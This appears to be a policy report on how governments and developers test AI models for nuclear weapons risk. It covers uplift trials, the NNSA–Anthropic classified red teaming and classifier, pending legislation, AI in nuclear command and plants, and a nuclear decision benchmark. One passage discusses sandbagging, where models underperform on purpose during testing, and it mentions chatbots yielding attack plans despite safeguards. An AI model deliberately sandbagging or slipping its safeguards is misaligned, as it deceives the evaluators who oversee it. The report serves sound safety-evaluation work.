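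Ratios can also make a small difference look large when success is rare. An increase from 1 to 5 per cent is a fivefold uplift but a difference of only 4 percentage points. An increase from 50 to 90 per cent is less than a twofold uplift, though the difference is 40 points. A programme that tests models for nuclear risk should publish both success rates, where secrecy allows, so that readers can calculate either measure.

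A nuclear trial also poses a legal difficulty, because forty people who spend two days planning a weapon might write something the government considers Restricted Data. The trial would have to take place in a classified setting or use a harmless task that draws on similar skills. A substitute task is cheaper, but testers would have to argue that success at it predicts success at the real one.

### What the model should be compared with

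The Nth Country Experiment shows how much capable people could do without AI. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to obtain any material or build anything.

Trained physicists, then, may already be likely to succeed at the design stage without help, so a model could add little to their chance of eventual success. It might still save them a lot of time. Suppose a model would let a similar team finish in six months instead of nearly three years. A one-year trial would show the maximum uplift, because only the team with the model would finish. A trial would show no uplift if it lasted two days, because neither team would finish, or three years, because both would. Testers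 therefore need to choose a deadline that fits the actor, such as the length of time a group could expect to stay hidden.

The experiment is an imperfect baseline. It tested only one team, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. The physicists could also propose experiments and have laboratory staff tell them the likely results, help that no terrorist group would have. On the other hand, they worked without the internet. Their result also does not apply to people with no scientific training, whom a patient and knowledgeable adviser might help much more.

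Testers must also decide which tools the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots became common, and Anthropic's 2025 tests used 2023 as the reference year. Testers could instead compare each new model with what people can already use, including older models.

Measuring uplift against the previous model rather than against no AI can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an actor has a 10 per cent chance of completing some stage without AI, and each of six successive models adds 5 percentage points. A developer that compares each model with its predecessor, and acts only on an uplift of at least 10 points, would not act on any of them, even though the sixth raises the actor's chance by 30 points compared with no AI.

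A fixed baseline better shows Congress how much AI as a whole has changed the risk. But if similar models are already available, it exaggerates what withholding one model would achieve, so a decision about a single release also needs a comparison with current tools. Fixed baselines are also becoming harder to use, since testers would have to recreate an internet without AI search or AI-written pages.

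### How hard the testers try

A trial that compares the right groups can still underestimate the model if the testers don't bring out its full ability. Testers usually start by removing the model's refusals, but Anthropic found that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. A model might also do badly on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by using methods that overcome it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. The second option is safer, but a nuclear tester would need some evidence for where to set the bound, such as the model's general performance in physics.

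Test results also depend heavily on how much compute a model may use while working. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of tokens the model can process in each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, ran models with much larger limits than usual. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 per cent of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity challenges were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

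AISI also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full limit would cost $25 in the first case and $500 in the second. A terrorist group could afford $500, and a state could afford thousands of such attempts.

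Low token limits hide most of a model's ability on the longest tasks, because the model runs out of tokens on those first. They also make progress look slower, since newer models make better use of extra compute. AISI found that the trend in cyber ability among models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An agency that kept the same low limit every year would therefore underestimate both capability and how fast it is rising.

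AISI did not test nuclear tasks, and the effect may be weaker for some of them. Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as it can with code and mathematics. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Extra compute might help a nuclear programme a lot with calculations and software, but less with unfamiliar machinery, where feedback is slow and costly. Testers could check this by raising the limit until the score stops improving, and could publish the whole curve instead of a single score. They should also retest old models occasionally, because falling prices let more people afford large amounts of compute.

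### What developers publish about nuclear risk

Developers often report on nuclear weapons under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). This can make it seem that a company tests all four when nearly all its results are biological. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety testing by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, helps to separate the four categories.

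| Developer | Its own nuclear tests | Place of nuclear risk in its frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two sets of knowledge questions for deep research (2025) | Under study in the voluntary framework; named in the legal one, without its own risk levels |
| Anthropic | None; relies on NNSA, with unpublished results | No threshold in the voluntary policy; covered by a separate legal framework |
| Google DeepMind | Open-ended questions led by experts | Part of a general CBRN category |
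| xAI | None for Grok 4 (2025) | Judged low without testing in 2025; part of a general CBRN category in 2026 |

None of the four has published a capability threshold specifically for nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved nuclear risk out of the most closely watched part of their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed it as a "tracked" risk, the kind for which the company measures every major model against set levels. In April 2025 OpenAI made it a "research category", for which the company works on threat models and tests but has no level at which particular safeguards become mandatory.

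OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must have a plausible path, be severe, be something the actor could not already cause without advanced AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The relevant capability must also be measurable. A nuclear explosion would be severe and impossible to remedy, so the difficulty must lie with the other three criteria. Measurement is probably the main one, since OpenAI says that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. That is understandable for a company without access to classified information, but it means that a large risk can go untracked because it is hard to measure.

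OpenAI's legal framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists nuclear attacks among the risks it covers, but the two higher levels in its CBRN scale describe only biological and chemical threats. A model that became very good at nuclear weapons work and nothing else would not clearly reach either level. OpenAI says it will keep developing nuclear threat models with national security officials.

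Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered nuclear weapons, but the thresholds in its current voluntary policy do not. The current policy does have a threshold for AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, but for now Anthropic's tests for it cover only AI research. The separate framework that Anthropic published to comply with California's law includes nuclear threats. NNSA's tests may well be better than any Anthropic could run itself, but the public has no results to examine.

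Google DeepMind appears to do more nuclear testing of its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's experts ask open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, including adversarial ones, and assess the answers qualitatively. The company also reports three public benchmarks, but they cover only biology and chemistry. In an earlier edition of its report, the institute noted that Meta mentioned its own expert-designed tests but gave minimal details and no numbers.

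xAI's position may have changed. It did not test Grok 4 for nuclear capabilities, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a CBRN assessment under a newer framework. That heading is not enough to establish that the company now runs nuclear tests. It would help if developers reported each of the four kinds of weapon separately and wrote "not tested" where that is the case.

### Material, industry and expertise

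xAI gave three reasons for expecting Grok 4 to make no meaningful difference to nuclear weapons development. Governments restrict the relevant information, so a model is unlikely to have learned it in training. Monitoring and controls make the material hard to get. And xAI instructs the model to refuse such requests.

Keeping weapon design information secret offers less protection than it seems to, since the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible design without access to classified information. Model refusals also offer limited protection. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with four leading chatbots despite their safeguards.

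The argument from material is much stronger. The Frontier Model Forum calls access to high-quality nuclear material the principal bottleneck, and concludes that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may be a more appropriate focus than testing AI models. The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives the argument some support. The wealthy Japanese cult, which released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also been interested in nuclear weapons but made no progress toward acquiring them.

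Yet advice can also help people get material. All three kinds of help that the Forum's experts identified concern facilities and their staff, so they could weaken the barrier the argument depends on. The Forum recognizes this risk, which is a good reason to test models for help with theft as well as design. These tests would closely resemble tests for help with attacks on other critical infrastructure, and developers could run many of them without nuclear secrets.

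The argument also applies much less to states. Libya bought enrichment equipment and secret weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, but had made little progress when it gave up its programme in 2003. It had money but too few people who could use what it had bought. A model that can diagnose faults and plan long engineering projects might have helped make up for that shortage. Some well-funded groups might be in a similar position if they ever obtained nuclear material, though this seems much less likely.

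AI may not transform such a programme. A state can hire foreign specialists or train its own, and much of what they know comes from years of practice that a model may not be able to replace. Inspectors and intelligence agencies may also discover the plant, however good the model's advice. But the risk would matter even if only a few states were in Libya's position, because the consequences of even one success would be so great.

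How much effort to put into testing models for nuclear risk therefore depends largely on whether a model can substitute for missing experts. Trials with novices cannot test this, but a biology exercise run by Anthropic comes closer. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

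Five teams are too few to support firm conclusions, and no group worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. A nuclear version could fix both problems. Testers could give engineers from ordinary industry, some with the model and some without, a long fault-finding problem on unfamiliar but harmless equipment, and compare both groups with specialists who know the equipment. This would need no classified information, and would test whether the model can provide the kind of help that Libya lacked.

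## Classified testing by the nuclear weapons agency

Only people with security clearances, working on secure computers, can ask a model some of the most important nuclear questions. NNSA has both, and it began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024.

The correct answers to test questions may be Restricted Data, and the questions can be sensitive too. If a weapons scientist asks ten detailed questions about one step and none about another, a reader could guess which step the laboratories consider difficult. The testers also need a place where they can lawfully store whatever the model writes.

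Classified tests can't use the ordinary online version of a model, because the developer's servers would receive every question, so a copy of the model has to run on a secure system. In NSM-25, a national security memorandum issued in October 2024, the Biden White House therefore asked NNSA to set up the "technical and legal tooling" for moving models quickly and safely to its testing facilities.

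### What testers need from a developer

At a minimum, testers need a working copy of the model and enough computing power to run it. With a sealed copy, which they can query but not inspect, they can run benchmarks and red teaming. If they also have the weights, they can train the model further and examine its internal calculations, which might help them notice if it is concealing capabilities. NSM-25 called for tests of models both as they arrived and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that could improve their performance. Testing modified models matters because a government that stole the weights could make the same changes.

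Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. The case for doing so is even stronger in nuclear testing, because so few people can do the work and they shouldn't spend their time working around refusals.

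The third requirement is technical information, such as what the training text contained, which tools the model works best with and how many tokens it can use productively on a problem. Without this information, testers can't tell from a low score on reactor physics questions how easily an attacker could overcome the weakness. If the developer removed most nuclear material from the training text, an attacker might be able to fill the gap with a few documents. Otherwise, the weakness is probably harder to fix.

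All this creates a security risk for the developer, since every extra copy of the weights has to be protected. A classified government network is probably safer than most companies' own systems, but a facility that held the weights of every leading model would be a very attractive target.

### The partnership with Anthropic

NNSA's red teaming started with Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a pilot programme that ran until February 2025 also let the agency test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic prepared the model through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

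After about a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard together. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic's staff without revealing all the secrets behind them.

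Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into concerning and benign in real time, rather like a spam filter. To test it, the company needed examples of both kinds of conversation, but NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated many more like them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300.

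Anthropic ran these synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the prompts' correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. By August 2025 it was using the classifier experimentally on some real Claude conversations and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

The public knows much less about the red teaming that came first. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations. Outsiders don't know whether Claude gave any answer that would have helped someone build a weapon, whether any of its output was Restricted Data, whether the testers had a version without safeguards, how long they spent, or what they compared the model with. The list of indicators doesn't answer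 these questions, because NNSA could have written it in response to alarming answers from Claude or only because users might ask alarming questions.

NNSA has a good reason to withhold some of the results. If it said publicly that a particular model can help with weapons design, a hostile government would know which model to steal. But the agency could probably publish how many models it has tested, what access it had to them and how long each test took. These facts would help outsiders judge how much to trust a reassuring statement, and would reveal little about weapons.

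### What the classifier's scores mean

In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures are enough to work out the mix of prompts. The only errors were the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that it missed, so if c is the share of all prompts that were concerning:

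0.052 × c = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

c ≈ 0.73

About 73 per cent of the prompts were therefore concerning. In a set of 300, that would be about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign conversations, but that is a small sample from which to conclude that it doesn't raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign conversations, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.963^81) of flagging none of the 81, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as roughly 3.7 per cent. The test is too small to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggests the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The detection rate is better supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 91 to 97 per cent.

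Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble real conversations, which may not be true. Anthropic says that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real ones are often ambiguous. The scores may also overstate the classifier's performance if Anthropic measured them on prompts it had already used to improve the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. Anthropic may have kept a separate set for the final measurement, but its account doesn't mention one.

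A bigger difference is that concerning conversations made up most of the test, whereas Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Both numbers are invented, but the second is well within the range consistent with the test results.

| | Test of 300 prompts | A million conversations |
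|---|---|---|
| Concerning and flagged | 208 | 95 |
| Concerning but missed | 11 | 5 |
| Benign but flagged | 0 | 9,999 |
| Benign and not flagged | 81 | 989,901 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 100% | 0.9% |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, even though the classifier would detect concerning conversations as well as it did in the test. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because never flagging anything would be correct for about 99.99 per cent of the million conversations but would miss every concerning one.

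The flags would still be useful as a starting point for closer review, because they would reduce a million conversations to about 10,000 that included nearly all the concerning ones. But a company that banned or reported users after a single flag would be wrong about 99 times in 100. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. To confirm a rate that low, testers would need about 30,000 benign conversations without a single false flag, about a hundred times as many prompts as Anthropic's whole test set.

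In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context made it clear that people were only discussing the news.

In the invented example, if this second step removed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, about 100 false flags and 95 correct ones would remain. Anthropic has not published the real figures. The episode also suggests that the false-positive rate varies, and may rise whenever nuclear weapons are in the news. A test set written when they were not in the news could easily miss this. The second step reviews only conversations that the classifier has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't recover the concerning conversations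 that the classifier missed.

The classifier also identified deliberately concerning prompts in actual use. Some of Anthropic's own red teamers had sent them to Claude as part of their routine work, without knowing that the company had switched the classifier on. This is mildly encouraging, but the prompts may have been easier to recognize than those of someone trying to avoid attention, and Anthropic doesn't report whether any got through.

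### Evidence about safeguards, not capability

Even a perfect classifier would not show how dangerous the model behind it is. A developer could use the same classifier with two models, one that knows almost nothing about nuclear weapons and another that could take the place of a missing expert, and the classifier could recognize a worrying question equally well in both cases. Its score measures how likely the company is to notice the question, but the risk also depends on how good the model's answer would be.

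Anthropic monitors only part of its traffic, so its chance of noticing a concerning conversation is lower than the classifier's score. If it monitored 20 per cent, a hypothetical figure, the classifier would catch about 19 per cent of concerning conversations (0.2 × 0.948). Catching a conversation may not prevent it either, since the user may have read the answer before anyone reviews the flag.

A developer with a highly capable model and an excellent classifier might reasonably offer the model to the public, but it would still need very good security for the weights, because the classifier doesn't protect them. NNSA should therefore report its findings on a model's abilities separately from its findings on the safeguards. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a figure like 96 per cent for a measure of how safe the model is.

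### Voluntary access and compulsion

Anthropic contributed a model and the engineers to build a safeguard, and NNSA contributed knowledge that no company could lawfully have obtained alone. A developer would probably do this work less well under threat of a fine than through cooperation.

Voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to nuclear risk. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". In September an appeals court upheld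 the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

It is not clear how the review affected the nuclear tests. Anthropic's page about its work with the department lists the classifier among "past projects", which may only mean that its development was finished. A dispute over how the military uses a model is a poor reason to stop checking whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and if anything, a government that distrusts a company has more reason to test its models.

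The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can make exceptions, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An exception can last no more than a year, so it would be a weak basis for a permanent testing programme.

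S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill now before the U.S. Congress, would require developers, whose cooperation is now voluntary, to take part in the Energy Department's programme and provide the materials that the Secretary requests. These could include a model's code, training data and weights, and details of its design and training. A developer that refused would face a ban on deployment and fines of at least $1 million a day.

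For the largest companies, the ban would matter much more than the minimum fine. A developer that refused for a whole quarter would owe at least about $90 million, which is less than 1 per cent of Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Because the same fine could ruin a start-up, a fine based on revenue or AI spending would put more equal pressure on large and small developers.

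The ban has limits too. The bill defines deployment as giving others access outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a model internally during a dispute, though the daily fine would continue. The ban also depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test results. A developer that had handed over everything the Secretary asked for would be in compliance, and could apparently release the model before the testers finished, or after they found something alarming.

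The power to demand weights is the most controversial part, and S. 2938 contains no specific rules for protecting them. The power is useful because some tests need the weights, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer them. But many tests need only a sealed copy of the model without safeguards. It would be sensible to require one from every covered developer, and to let the Secretary demand weights only after explaining in writing why a sealed copy isn't enough. Congress should also specify whether the secure access that the ATOMIC Act requires includes the weights.

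### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

For about a year and a half, a presidential instruction, NSM-25, was also a basis for NNSA's testing of AI models for nuclear risk. It gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek to develop facilities for rapid classified and unclassified testing that could use Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats. The facilities were to include automated tests, which the department would update regularly, and a way for human experts to question models.

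The department had 180 days to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish it within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model. The 30-day limit is demanding for such a small group of experts. If a full test takes 12 person-weeks, as in the earlier screening example, about three people could test one model in time. If four companies submitted models in the same month, NNSA would need about 12 people.

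The department also had to report to the president within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each report would summarize the findings, recommend any corrective action and assess whether the testing methods were good enough. The assessment of methods was particularly valuable because it would help the president judge how much to rely on a finding that a model was safe.

None of these instructions is still in force, because NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance. NSPM-11's public text doesn't assign anyone to test commercial models for nuclear risk. It allows joint red teaming with willing companies, but as part of helping them secure their technology. It also set a 90-day deadline, in early September, for a classified annex. The annex could assign nuclear-risk testing, but the public has no way to check.

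NNSA can still test a model if a developer offers one, because the new memorandum leaves agencies' legal authority intact. But no public rule now requires it to test models, to finish within a set time or to tell the president what it found. One of the better arguments for the ATOMIC Act is that only Congress could repeal a duty set by statute, whereas the nuclear testing duty in NSM-25 lasted less than two years.

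### Energy or Commerce

The 2024 memorandum also divided testing between departments. According to AIP's summary at the time, Commerce's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, would run voluntary unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that Commerce's testing role excluded nuclear risks. Other agencies were to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute would be the main channel for warning developers of serious dangers, including those found by other agencies.

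That division is no longer backed by a presidential order, but CAISI has kept expanding. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that these build on CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the centre has since renegotiated to reflect the new administration's priorities. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

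CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies may take part. NNSA could therefore use the agreements to get access to models from all five companies. NIST has not reported any tests for nuclear risks under the agreements so far.

CAISI would be a convenient host for a programme that tests models for nuclear risk. It has working relationships with the main developers and much more experience than the weapons laboratories in getting the best performance out of a commercial model. Developers would probably prefer to hand over a model once than to arrange separate cyber, biological and nuclear tests. A single host could also compare the results more easily, which would help it notice a model that was hiding its abilities.

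But Commerce could not grade the most important answers on its own. It would have to borrow NNSA's cleared weapons scientists, secure computers, and officials who can decide whether an output is Restricted Data. The nuclear tests themselves belong with NNSA because it is easier to teach weapons scientists to prompt a model than to give AI testers decades of weapons experience.

A recent law on NNSA's budget also affects the choice. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, an entry in a database of AI laws, from 2026 onward NNSA may spend its money for AI research, programmes and computing only on its nuclear security missions. Testing whether a model could help someone obtain a nuclear weapon almost certainly qualifies, so the law should not obstruct the core of the ATOMIC Act. Testing the same model for biological risks or its effect on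 the labour market probably would not qualify.

This would be a bigger problem for S. 2938, whose programme also covers civil liberties, economic competition and other subjects. The Energy Department could run that programme through an office outside NNSA, which section 3117 expressly permits, but that office might have trouble using the weapons laboratories for non-nuclear work. The section lets only customers outside the Energy Department use NNSA's resources for a wider national security AI programme, provided they pay the full cost and the work doesn't interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission. On a literal reading, Commerce could therefore hire Los Alamos for a general AI test more easily than another Energy Department office could.

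The total cost need not be very high. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, the roughly 280 person-weeks of full testing in the screening example would cost about $2.8 million a year, plus computing and secure facilities. The supply of cleared experts is likely to be a tighter limit than money, because testing chatbots takes them away from work on the stockpile.

Both departments also have conflicts of interest. The Energy Department is a customer of the companies it would test. Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models, and Lawrence Livermore uses Claude. Its officials might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed a supplier. Commerce promotes American industry, and CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. If either department both wrote the test and judged the results, Mingyan Liu's criticism of the cyber benchmark in the Federation of American Scientists article would apply to it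 too.

S. 2938 offers a partial remedy. It calls for classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations, where feasible. Graders who don't know whose model produced an answer can't easily favour a supplier or punish a company in dispute with the president. They might still recognize a model from its style, but blind grading would be inexpensive, and Congress could add it to the ATOMIC Act.

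CAISI should probably negotiate access and test general abilities, while NNSA writes and runs the nuclear tests. This resembles the 2024 division of work, but it should be set in statute. The ATOMIC Act already assigns the nuclear tests to NNSA. An amendment could let NNSA receive models through CAISI's agreements and require it to tell CAISI whether a developer needs to act, in a form that CAISI's staff may lawfully see.

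## Testing AI used in nuclear command and nuclear facilities

NNSA can test a commercial model before anyone has decided how to use it. Once a warning centre or power plant installs an AI system, the danger depends mostly on how it is used: what data it receives, who reads its output, and how long they have to check it.

The system can also be very small. Suppose a contractor trains a network with 10 million parameters on a billion radar tracks to tell missiles from other objects. At six operations per parameter for each track, the training takes 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a billionth of the usual threshold of 10^26. The contractor may also have spent little on AI, so a rule aimed at large developers would probably not cover the contractor.

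### From sensor to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that detects an attack, informs the president and carries orders to the forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* divides it into early warning, decision-making and force deployment, and AI could be used in any of the three.

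*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Defense Department's adoption of AI, although some work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* expresses more concern because it also counts the intelligence, targeting and decision-support tools around the nuclear forces. Including these tools seems right for judging risk, since officers interpreting a missile warning will also look at ordinary intelligence.

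Missile warning starts with sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other software could look for readings that suggest a broken sensor, which would be valuable because equipment has caused false alarms before. In 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that did not exist. But a filter that removes false tracks can also remove a real one, and the operators would not know there was anything to check. Testers need to measure how often the filter keeps false tracks and how often it removes real ones, since a developer can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other.

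At the warning stage, software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier missiles. The comparison is likely to be least reliable for events unlike any on record. In 1995, Russian radar crews briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an attack. Testers could leave some types of launch out of the training data, then check whether the system reports low confidence on them or matches them to the nearest known type with high confidence.

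The next stage is advice. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The obvious risk is a clear summary that omits the doubts in the original reports. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also fear that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and speed up escalation. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is more hopeful. It describes how several models could map escalation, enemy perceptions and ways to end a war, and examine millions of scenarios where a human staff could examine only a handful. This benefit seems more plausible in peacetime planning than in the first minutes of a warning, when a president has no time to read about even a dozen scenarios.

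A person deciding whether to act may approve what the system recommends without really checking it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning was false, partly because a real American attack was very unlikely to begin with only five missiles. He relied on a sense of the political and military context, which Agahi thinks AI systems may lack.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such a check can reduce risk. Suppose software wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 ambiguous events, and an officer who checks independently misses 1 in 100 of those errors. Together they let through 1 false warning in 100,000 events. If the officer accepts the software's report unchecked half the time, the figure rises to about 1 in 2,000. A test of the software alone would not detect this roughly 50-fold increase.

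Agahi sees this danger in conventional war too. The US military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi treats the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. Bad intelligence can also mislead human analysts, but faster targeting leaves them less time to discover the mistake.

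AI could also fail after the decision. A tool that guards the communications network might mistake a genuine order, such as one telling a submarine to stand down, for an intrusion and cut the channel.

### Reactors and site security

American nuclear plants are adopting AI much faster than the nuclear forces appear to be. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to use AI in their operations this year, and that most have done so. One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant that Atomic Canyon launched in August. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), it is available to plants that belong to the industry bodies that helped develop it.

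The most likely failure of an AI assistant at a nuclear plant is a mundane one, such as giving a technician an out-of-date procedure. In a control room, an assistant might present only one explanation for a fault and make the staff slower to consider others. Testers could measure this in the simulators where operators already train. They could give crews a fault, make the assistant wrong in some runs, and record how often and how quickly the crews notice the error.

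AI camera software used for site security might miss an intruder, or raise so many false alarms that guards stop responding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already stages mock attacks on plants, and the mock attackers could try to fool the software as well as the guards.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI graded possible uses by how much they automate decisions, from offering insight to running without human intervention. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in September that a new strategy would appear in the coming months. NRC rules have long allowed only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls. This limits what an AI system can do by itself, but not how far operators rely on its advice. The new strategy ought to address that reliance.

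The commission also uses AI. Basia Sall, its deputy chief AI officer, says the technology is shortening licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If an applicant and the NRC's reviewers rely on similar models, they may overlook the same mistake, so the commission should test its tools for errors they share with the industry's tools.

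### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The largest public test of how language models answer questions about nuclear policy appeared on 3 December 2026. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons.

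Each scenario puts a state in a difficult position and has the model recommend one of a few actions. In the escalation scenarios, the model can choose no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. These variations produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for 380,560 responses.

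Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's escalation responses, but nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of use and threats ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. The models were also inconsistent, as the table shows for the escalation prompts.

| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Nuclear option in some runs but not others |
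|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |

A staff officer who asked DeepSeek's model the same question twice could easily get a nuclear threat one time and a conventional response the other. But a more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model, and it chose both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model. A single average score for restraint would hide this combination.

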